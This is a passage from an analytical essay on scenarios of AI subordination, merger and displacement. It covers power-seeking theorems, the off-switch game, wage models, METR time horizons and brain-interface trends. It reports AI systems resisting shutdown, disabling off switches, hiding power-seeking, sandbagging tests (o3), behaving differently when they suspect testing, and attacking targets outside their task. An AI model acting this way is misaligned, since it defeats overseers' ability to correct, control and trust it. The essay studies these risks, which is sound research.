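The proof starts with any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a spot in the right-hand room. The resulting reward function makes going right better than shutting down. Every reward function that favours shutdown has such a partner, so at least as many favour going right. The gap widens when the agent has more places to go. For example, if a patient agent can reach and stay in any of 1,000 final states, one of which is shutdown, and every ordering of the rewards is equally likely, shutdown has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Turner and colleagues also discuss the video game Pac-Man, where a player who avoids the ghosts keeps thousands of possible outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

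Turner and colleagues caution that none of this proves that a superintelligent machine would seek power. The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds, while the policies that machines learn are rarely optimal. It also gives every reordering of the rewards equal weight, although designers usually try to choose good rewards. A deeper difficulty is that a trained network need not represent or pursue reward, the signal that the training algorithm uses to adjust it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes this warning to Turner, who has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

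Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close part of the gap. They assume that an agent learns some goal during training and consider all the goals compatible with that training. They argue that the agent will probably avoid shutdown if it meets a new situation where it can. Their result no longer requires the agent to pursue reward, but it does require the agent to have a goal.

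Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a sound theorem of this kind would establish too little. Agents may not pursue power even when it would help them reach their goals, and they may pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument for displacement has to show that machines would have no similar scruples.

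Thorstad also objects to the method of counting reward functions. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that a machine can move between but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If real machines would enter, engineers have an easy fix for machines that resist shutdown. If machines would instead value Dreamland's states about equally, the number of available states is a poor guide to what they will do. A defender could reply that useful machines have goals in the outside world, which they couldn't achieve inside Dreamland. But that reply relies on the informal argument rather than a count over all possible reward functions, and the informal argument needs evidence about the goals machines actually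 acquire.

Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goal. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such errors depend heavily on the systems being simple. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence about its goals, because a model can say what people want to hear without acting on the same priorities.

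Tarsney was responding to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. He drops the assumptions about rewards and describes agents as choosing among *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. Under several precise definitions of "larger", an agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to take the more powerful option as the less powerful one. But Tarsney also proves that no measure of this kind can rank every pair of options. An agent that likes most outcomes wants the power to prevent the few terrible ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants the power to bring about the few good ones. Predicting which kind of power an agent will choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

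In Tarsney's framework, no agent could do better than to have absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to how machines will behave when they have a good chance of near-absolute power than when they are surrounded by strong rivals, because seeking power would then be risky and use up resources.

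The argument from goals therefore depends on how far ahead one machine, or a group acting as one, could get. Takahashi gives a reason to doubt that a modest lead would be enough to dominate rivals. An agent would have to predict their behaviour, and the computation needed for many such problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each extra variable doubles the work, a machine with 1,000 times its rival's computing power can handle only about ten more variables. Takahashi allows that an agent that gained a large lead by luck might still make it permanent before the others caught up.

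### Deference and the off switch

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Instrumental convergence suggests that a capable machine would try to stop them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which it would not. The paper assumes that the machine aims only to give a human what she wants, that it is unsure what that is, and that she tends to choose what is better for her. The machine can then learn about what she wants from whether she presses the switch, so it has a reason to let her decide.

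In the game, a robot is considering some action. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she never errs, waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the action whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a human who never errs, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

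Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting yields 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, which simplifies to 6 − 10e. This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The limit is the same as the probability that the action is bad, so it falls as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
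|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% of the time |

With these payoffs, the robot defers only while it expects the human to be wrong less often than its own best guess. This is a problem for an argument about superior machines, because they would usually be the better judges. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes a mistake. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. A superintelligence might have similar grounds for not letting adults switch it off.

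A constant error rate is less favorable to people than the model in *The Off-Switch Game*, where the human errs less when more is at stake. In that model, she allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. If β is 5, she chooses wrongly about 12% of the time when the stakes are 10 and about 45% of the time when they are 1. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rejects such assumptions as typically unrealistic and shows that, for any pattern of beliefs and errors, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. People could easily err most on high-stakes decisions, which are often unlike anything they have faced before.

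Designers could try to keep the robot uncertain about what the human wants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. A company under competitive pressure would therefore have a reason to sell a less uncertain machine. The result that an uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her use of the switch. A robot with another source of information might do better to disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself, and a machine trained on much of what people have written has many such sources.

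The best reply is that people may have information the machine lacks, so even a machine that understood their preferences perfectly could benefit from a human veto. This is a firmer reason for deference than ignorance about preferences, but it holds only while people know something relevant that the machine can't find out more easily in another way.

In the off-switch game, the robot can always disable the switch, so the human decides only when the robot expects her decision to help. Subordination requires either a switch the robot cannot disable or a robot that defers even when it expects the human to be wrong. In 2015 Nate Soares and co-authors tried to modify a machine's goals so that it would accept shutdown without otherwise behaving differently. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this work achieved was a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching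 itself off. Both approaches also assume that engineers can give a machine the goals they choose, which the argument for displacement denies.

### Wages and comparative advantage

People could lose influence even to machines that always obey orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* holds that people's influence rests partly on the value of their work. If so, they could lose influence if their work loses value. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into small tasks of differing complexity, with technology automating ever more complex ones. In this model, automation pushes wages down by crowding workers into the remaining tasks, while the accumulation of capital, such as buildings and equipment, pushes wages up by making labour relatively scarcer.

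Which force is stronger depends on the most complex tasks. If the distribution of task complexity has an infinite, thick enough tail, there is always enough work for people, and wages may rise forever. If the complexity of what people can do is limited and machines reach that limit, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises four scenarios from the model. In the business-as-usual scenario, task complexity has no upper limit, and the share of tasks that machines cannot do shrinks at a constant rate. In the baseline AGI scenario, complexity has an upper limit and machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages grow at first but collapse before full automation, after which labour and computing power earn equal returns. In another scenario, the collapse starts as early as year 3.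 These results depend on assumptions about task complexity, which nobody has measured. The 20-year figure is the upper end of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's range for the arrival of AGI. Still, the model shows that wages could keep rising while machines took over nearly all of today's tasks, if the remaining tasks stayed valuable enough.

*Comparative advantage* seems to offer a more general reassurance. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as their relative abilities differ. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write two reports or draw ten designs, while a person can write one report or draw one design. The machine could draw five designs in the time it takes to write a report, while the person could draw only one. If the person takes over two reports, the machine has an hour free to draw ten more designs, and the two can share the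 gain.

But a person can gain from trade without earning a living wage. If the machine costs 1 dollar an hour and writes two reports an hour, each report costs 50 cents. A person who writes one report an hour cannot earn more than 50 cents an hour, because an employer would use the machine rather than pay more. Working 16 hours a day would bring in at most 8 dollars, which is better than having no job but may not be enough to live on.

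The wage ceiling depends on the price of machine time as well as on the machine's skill. If machines were so scarce that an hour of their time cost 100 dollars, the person could earn up to 50 dollars an hour for the same reports. Comparative advantage therefore protects people only while computing power stays expensive, and in most scenarios with superior machines it becomes cheap and plentiful. Korinek and Suh also warn that wages may fall further if growth is limited by a shortage of a resource that nobody can produce more of. Land could be such a resource, and if the owners of machines bid up its price, food and housing would become more expensive just as wages fell.

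Wages could collapse without humans being displaced. Pensioners and shareholders already live without wages, and they keep their votes and property. People who owned the machines, or taxed them, could live on the returns. *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that their votes and property would stay secure once states no longer needed their work. That is a political question, and it can't be settled with a model of wages.

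### Selection and resistance

In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives a reason to expect AI systems to gain power as they take over work. Natural selection can act on anything, not only living things, that varies, passes traits to successors and has some variants that spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions because companies build many of them, develop new models from old ones and copy what succeeds. Competing companies and armies have an incentive to give decisions to systems that work quickly with little supervision. Hendrycks expects systems that are good at gaining influence and preserving themselves to become common, even if no engineer intends it. Strong rivals weaken the argument from convergent goals, because they put near-absolute power out of reach, but rivalry drives the process Hendrycks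 describes.

Charles Simon, an AI developer, expects selection to make machines safer. In *Will computers revolt?* (2019), he points out that developers constantly replace old hardware and designs, so a system that resisted replacement would be a nuisance and lose out to one that did not. Developers would keep systems whose goals made them pleasant, useful and safe. This selection works only as far as developers can tell what a system's goals are. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that seeking power often leads to useful results, which developers reward. If they penalise only the power-seeking they notice, they could train systems to hide it. Customers may also prefer independent machines. Takahashi expects that if people judge an automated machine by how long it can run without instructions, they will seek more autonomy for as long as the cost is reasonable.

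In Simon's most peaceful scenario, pleasant machines gradually come to control more and more of society without using force. Leaders follow the machines' advice because it is usually right, and a president is unlikely to unplug a machine that helped win the election. The public barely notices the change. Simon calls this peaceful coexistence, but it becomes displacement once people can no longer take back control.

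Petr Jedlička doubts that people would be so passive. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the disruption would hold back AI development too. The objection rests on social mechanisms, the recurrent processes by which people and institutions respond to a technology, and Jedlička wants gradual scenarios to specify them. One mechanism is interpretation. People act on what they believe AI will do, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down. Another is organised resistance. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and more recently American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI. Responses could also differ between countries. The European Union, for example, may be better placed than the United States to cushion job losses. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which the expectation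 of superintelligence provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly before superintelligence exists.

Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people resist machines than that their resistance succeeds. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that governments that suppress an uprising may strengthen the existing order. Some of his mechanisms also favour the machines, because people whose jobs depend on AI companies, or who grow attached to AI companions, could defend the technology against its critics. He therefore makes a smooth displacement of humans less plausible, but he does not show that people would keep control.

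Hendrycks's argument also suggests an answer to Jedlička's point about differences between countries. If one country restricts AI and falls behind, pressure from less cautious rivals could force it to lift those restrictions. Whether restrictions last would then depend on how much of an advantage unrestricted AI gives and whether governments can agree to forgo it.

### When a human part is worth keeping

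Merger may not avoid these problems, even if people who became partly machine no longer had to control machines or compete with them from outside. These composites would still face machines with no human part. In open competition, a composite can hold its position only if the value its human part adds outweighs the time and upkeep it needs and the mistakes it makes.

This condition becomes harder to meet if machines get faster and the human part does not. Suppose a machine takes 36 seconds to produce a design, and a human part improves the design but adds 4 seconds. The composite produces 90 designs an hour against the machine's 100, so the human part has to make each design at least 11% more valuable. If the machine becomes ten times faster, it takes 3.6 seconds and the composite takes 7.6, so the human part has to more than double the value of each design. Takahashi attributes the brain's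 response time of about 100 milliseconds to its size and the speed of its nerve signals, and a better connection to a computer would change neither.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom objects to brain interfaces on similar grounds. Surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and a healthy person could get most of the same benefits from a device outside the skull. He also argues that the brain is usually limited by how fast it can make sense of information, since the eyes already deliver millions of bits a second. Brains also don't store ideas in a common format that would let people download knowledge or exchange thoughts directly. An implant could avoid the brain's slow processing by doing some of the thinking itself, as Kurzweil imagines, but then the machine part would supply the added value, and the human part would still have to contribute enough to be worth keeping.

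Uploading is a better reply to this objection because it removes the biological tissue altogether. An uploaded mind could run on faster hardware, copy itself and add memory, and Bostrom considers this a more plausible route to superintelligence than implants. But an upload would still have the structure of a human mind, which evolution shaped for other purposes, while the designers of a wholly artificial mind could leave out whatever was not useful. Uploads might edit themselves to keep up, but Bostrom describes how they could end up replacing one mental function after another with more efficient programs until nobody conscious remains. He also warns that the research needed for uploading might allow engineers to build competing brain-like AI before uploading works.

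Composites do not have to win an open competition if the law protects their position. Many countries use juries even though a judge sitting alone would be quicker, and a society could similarly reserve final decisions for composites. Somebody would have to enforce that rule against faster machines, and people without implants would face the same problem under subordination.

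## Extrapolated trends in computing, task length and brain interfaces

Whether human-machine composites could hold their own against machines depends partly on how fast each side improves. Several writers have used rates of improvement to put dates on the endings. If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, its value after a time t is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the starting value and d is the doubling time. The wait until it reaches a target is d × log2(target / H0). Something that stands at 10 and doubles every two years reaches 80 after three doublings, or six years. If the true starting value is half the estimate, the wait grows by one doubling time. If the true doubling time is twice the estimate, the whole wait doubles. Nothing in the formula guarantees that the doubling will continue, or that reaching the target will have the effect a forecaster expects.

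### From computing power to human-level machines

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have enough processing power and memory to match human intelligence in the 2020s. In a book extract, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he based his estimate of the brain's processing power on the retina, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

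The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS. As an illustrative check on his date, suppose a desktop computer starts at 1,000 MIPS. It would need 16.6 doublings to reach 100 million MIPS, which would take about 25 years at 18 months per doubling. Raising the estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold would add only five years.

The inference from computing power to intelligence is much less secure. Moravec held that growth in computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In a published exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), Moravec replied to this school of thought that most human intuition is unconscious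 and needs enormous processing power and accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whose computers were supposed to matter. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, he argued, a funder could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Hanson's question was a good one, because hardware and AI can improve together for decades without anyone knowing how much of the progress the hardware causes.

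Kurzweil plotted a slightly different quantity, the number of calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys. His curve starts with electromechanical tabulators around 1900 and continues through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In *The Singularity Is Near* he estimated the brain's capacity at 10^16 calculations per second, about 100 times Moravec's figure, and expected 1,000 dollars to buy that much by around 2020. He allowed most of another decade for the software, which he thought would come largely from scanning the brain and working out its methods, and so forecast human-level machines for 2029.

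Kurzweil's date of 2045 rests on a second calculation. He estimated that by the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars would buy 10^26 calculations per second, so spending a trillion dollars a year would add 10^35 calculations per second. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each come to 10^26, so one year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of humanity. Kurzweil described this as a billion times more intelligence, but that much more computing power need not produce a billion times as much of anything people would recognise as intelligence.

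Denning objects to this argument in *Three AI Futures* because exponential growth saturates in any one technology, and Kurzweil assumes that another technology will always be ready to continue it. Kurzweil's curve includes four such transitions, which give his assumption some support but are few from which to predict the next. Denning also doubts that intelligence is computable, because nobody knows how to describe, measure and represent practical skills or common sense in a form that a computer can process. This objection is weaker, because developers now train systems on examples and don't have to describe a skill before a machine can acquire it. Researchers can learn more about how far that method can go by testing machines than by counting their calculations.

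### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR measures each task's length by the average time of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to task length. The *50% time horizon* is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

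The horizon measures how difficult a task is, so a system with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. Its success rate on individual two-hour tasks can also differ from 50%. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

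METR's first paper on the measure (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks and calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Other estimates are about four months.

The individual values show why the estimates differ. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon grew 180-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling 7.5 times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be 5.6 months if the last value were 5 hours and 3.5 months if it were 66 hours.

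Opus 4.6 also outpaced a careful forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she concluded by early March that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

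The measurements are very uncertain because METR is running out of tasks that the best systems fail, and because it has timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

Two reanalyses suggest that the estimated growth rate is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and for people who failed the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but with a four-month doubling time, this would shift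 a forecast date by only about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise in time horizon from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 therefore exaggerates the improvement in ability. The later rise to 12 hours was even faster and lies outside this easier range, so Fithian's result does not account for the recent growth.

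### How far away is a year's work?

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. A horizon of 16 hours would have to double about seven times to reach that length, which would take 28 months if it doubled every four months and 49 months if it doubled every seven. This calculation starts at the point where METR's measurements become unreliable, and it uses a success rate of only 50%. The table repeats it for stricter starting points. All the resulting times are illustrative.

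| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Wait at a four-month doubling time | Wait at a seven-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours: 50% success on METR's tasks | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 4 hours: 80% success on METR's tasks | 9.0 | 36 months | 63 months |
| 16 minutes: 80% success on research tasks at OpenAI | 12.9 | 51 months | 90 months |

The last two starting points come from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam, which compares METR's results with AI companies' published records of their own research. The 16-minute figure for OpenAI includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and he puts the equivalent figure for Google at about 9 minutes. Benchmark-based estimates for the best current systems are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

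Part of this gap comes from the way METR chooses and times its tasks. The tasks given to people and machines are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people lack the background knowledge of someone already working on a project. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks rarely include penalties for mistakes and never involve dealing with other agents. It concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Success on METR's tasks is much weaker evidence than failure would be, but Witkin's conclusion goes too far, since a system that failed at well-specified software tasks would be unlikely to manage messier ones.

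METR has begun to test messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage of the update. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the systems did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

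Naam argues that real-world task horizons are growing far more slowly than forecasters expected, but the evidence from OpenAI is mixed. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The October success rate on the longer tasks was higher than the March rate on tasks half as long, so the length of task the agents could complete at that modest level of reliability more than doubled in seven months.

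Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success. Both findings could be right if agents' ability to finish some long jobs is improving faster than their reliability on short ones. On METR's own tasks, however, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Researchers may also be giving agents harder work as their trust in them grows, which would hide some of the improvement. Success also varies with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them.

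The doubling time may not stay constant if AI speeds up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on an 11-week METR investigation at the company. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily settle this disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

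Even a small acceleration would shorten the wait. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. The same assumption implies infinitely many doublings within 40 months, which is impossible, so the acceleration would have to stop at some point, and the early data would give little indication of when.

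In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest a more modest use for such trends. They advise planners to decide in advance which observable events would make them rethink their assumptions, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks without help. A 16-hour horizon would have to double only 2.3 times to reach two weeks' work, or 80 hours.

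### Neurons, data rates and brain maps

Merger depends on different trends. A brain implant has to exchange information with many neurons, while uploading requires researchers to map a brain in detail and run a working simulation of it. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years. In 2022 Anne Urai and colleagues updated the survey and found a doubling time of about five years for electrodes, which pick up the cells' electrical signals, and about a year and a half for optical imaging, in which a microscope films cells engineered to glow when they are active.

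The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, electrodes would need about 26 doublings to record all of them, which would take roughly 185 years at seven years per doubling or 130 at five. One laboratory had imaged about a million neurons in a mouse by 2021, so imaging needs only about 16 more doublings, or about 25 years. Imaging is advancing faster, but it is much harder to use in people because it requires genetically altered cells and because brain tissue scatters light so strongly that microscopes can image only about a millimetre deep.

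An implant can be useful without reaching every neuron, so the number of electrodes in human volunteers may be a better guide to near-term interfaces. The first volunteer in the BrainGate trials received about 100 electrodes in 2004, and the first volunteer with a device from Elon Musk's company Neuralink received 1,024 in 2024, which is a doubling about every six years.

More electrodes may not make people think or communicate faster. In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (2025), the biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour expresses only about 10 bits of information a second. A skilled typist, for example, presses about ten keys a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, so the brain discards nearly all of it. The estimate supports Bostrom's view that the brain's own processing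 is the bottleneck, and people with implants have so far controlled computers at roughly this rate or more slowly. Zheng and Meister count mainly deliberate choices, so their figure may understate what a device could learn from the brain's other activity. Even a figure 1,000 times higher would be tiny beside the hundreds of billions of bits a second that a single link between servers can carry.

Brain mapping has advanced faster. Researchers published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986 and that of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000, in 2024. At that rate, the number of neurons mapped would double every 4.3 years and researchers would map a human brain in the early 2100s. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, though, and better automation could bring that date forward. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which contains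 about half a billion connections between cells and is less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

A simulation also needs more than a wiring diagram. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, treats recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure and simulating it as separate capabilities. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for four decades, but no simulation yet reproduces all its behaviour.

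Larger simulations don't necessarily bring uploading closer. In 2025 a team ran a model of the mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team based the wiring on statistics about mouse brains in general, so the model was not a copy of any particular mouse's brain. Uploading a person would require the details that make one brain different from another.

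### Which endings the trends favour

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects reactions to METR's findings at Anthropic. Cotra expected systems that emerged from a feedback loop of AI improving AI to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict." This is a claim about ability. Whether a conflict would happen depends on the systems' goals and on who controls them. A time horizon measures neither, though people often treat evidence of rapid progress as evidence of displacement.

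Suppose someone gives subordination 20%, merger 10%, displacement 20% and the remainder 50%. She then sees several more years of exponential growth, which she thinks is twice as likely under each of the three endings as under the remainder. Her probabilities become 27%, 13%, 27% and 33%. The evidence has made a plateau less likely, but subordination and displacement are still equally likely. Faster growth could still favour displacement indirectly by leaving less time to check each new system before building the next, but how much depends on how quickly people can make machines safe.

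The gap between progress in machines and progress in interfaces matters for the merger scenario. In seven years, task length would double 12 times at the slower of the two rates in the table and 21 times at the faster one, while the number of neurons recorded would double once at Stevenson and Kording's rate. The timing matters more than the ratio, which means little because hours of work and numbers of neurons are different units. If machine progress continues for even a few more years, machines are likely to exceed people at most cognitive work well before implants or uploads let people think at machine speed. Kurzweil's schedule, in which people connect their brains to computers in the 2030s and improve along with them, would need a sharp break from the trends in electrodes and data rates.

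Superior machines might provide that break. If Amodei is right that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten, the slow trends in neuroscience would be a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Merger by 2100 could still be possible, but the machines would have to develop the technology first. Merger would then follow a period of subordination if people controlled the machines during that time, and would happen only on the machines' terms if people did not. Altman proposed merger as a way to avoid the problem of controlling superior machines, but this sequence makes it doubtful that merger would do so.

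## Tests and field records of present systems

An AI system that can finish a long task may not do it the way people asked. Researchers study this by putting systems in situations where breaking a rule would give them an advantage and counting how often they break it. Companies have also published accounts of agents that broke rules in the real world. Hospital records provide evidence on human-machine merger, and payroll records provide evidence on lost jobs. All of this evidence concerns machines much weaker than those in the scenarios. It can change the scenarios' relative odds only if something about today's machines, or about how people handle them, still holds once machines exceed people at nearly all cognitive work.

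### Training models not to act covertly

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured *covert actions*, in which a model hides or distorts information that the people in charge would want to know. In one test, a model taking a chemistry exam found a document saying that the company would not release models that scored too well. OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose to avoid scoring too well.

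The researchers wrote a short list of principles that forbid covert action and require the model to raise conflicts openly with people. They trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to recall these principles and reason about them before acting. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

Some of that fall may have come from models recognising that they were in a test. They often mentioned this possibility in their written reasoning, and more often after training. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if they believed they were in a test and more often if they did not. Suppose a trained model never acts covertly when it spots a test, does so 2% of the time when it believes the situation is real, and spots 80% of tests. The researchers would measure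 a rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the rate in real use. Nobody knows the true figures, but the gap between measured and real rates grows as models get better at telling tests from real use.

Forecasters who expect subordination should have predicted that training would greatly reduce covert action, since people can't keep authority over machines that training doesn't influence, and many who expect displacement should have predicted the same. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a capable machine behaves well until it can win, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test is a mild version of that. If the large fall was 85% likely under subordination and 75% likely under displacement (illustrative figures), someone who started at even odds would move only to 53% for subordination. Forecasters would have learned more if training had failed to reduce covert action at all, because that would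 have been surprising under subordination.

More capable models do not necessarily stay within their limits better. In September 2026, *The Next Web* reported on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. In a full simulation, the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3%. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards for Astra, so it did not test the product that customers use. These rates also can't be compared with the 0.4% for o3, because the tests are so different.

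### AI systems that correct other AI systems

The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on AI systems to work out how to make their successors trustworthy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried something similar on a small scale at Anthropic. They chose ten faults, including flattering users, stating known falsehoods under pressure, taking harmful actions to gain power, and *reward hacking* (gaming a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each fault, a team of five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that corrected it in a small open model.

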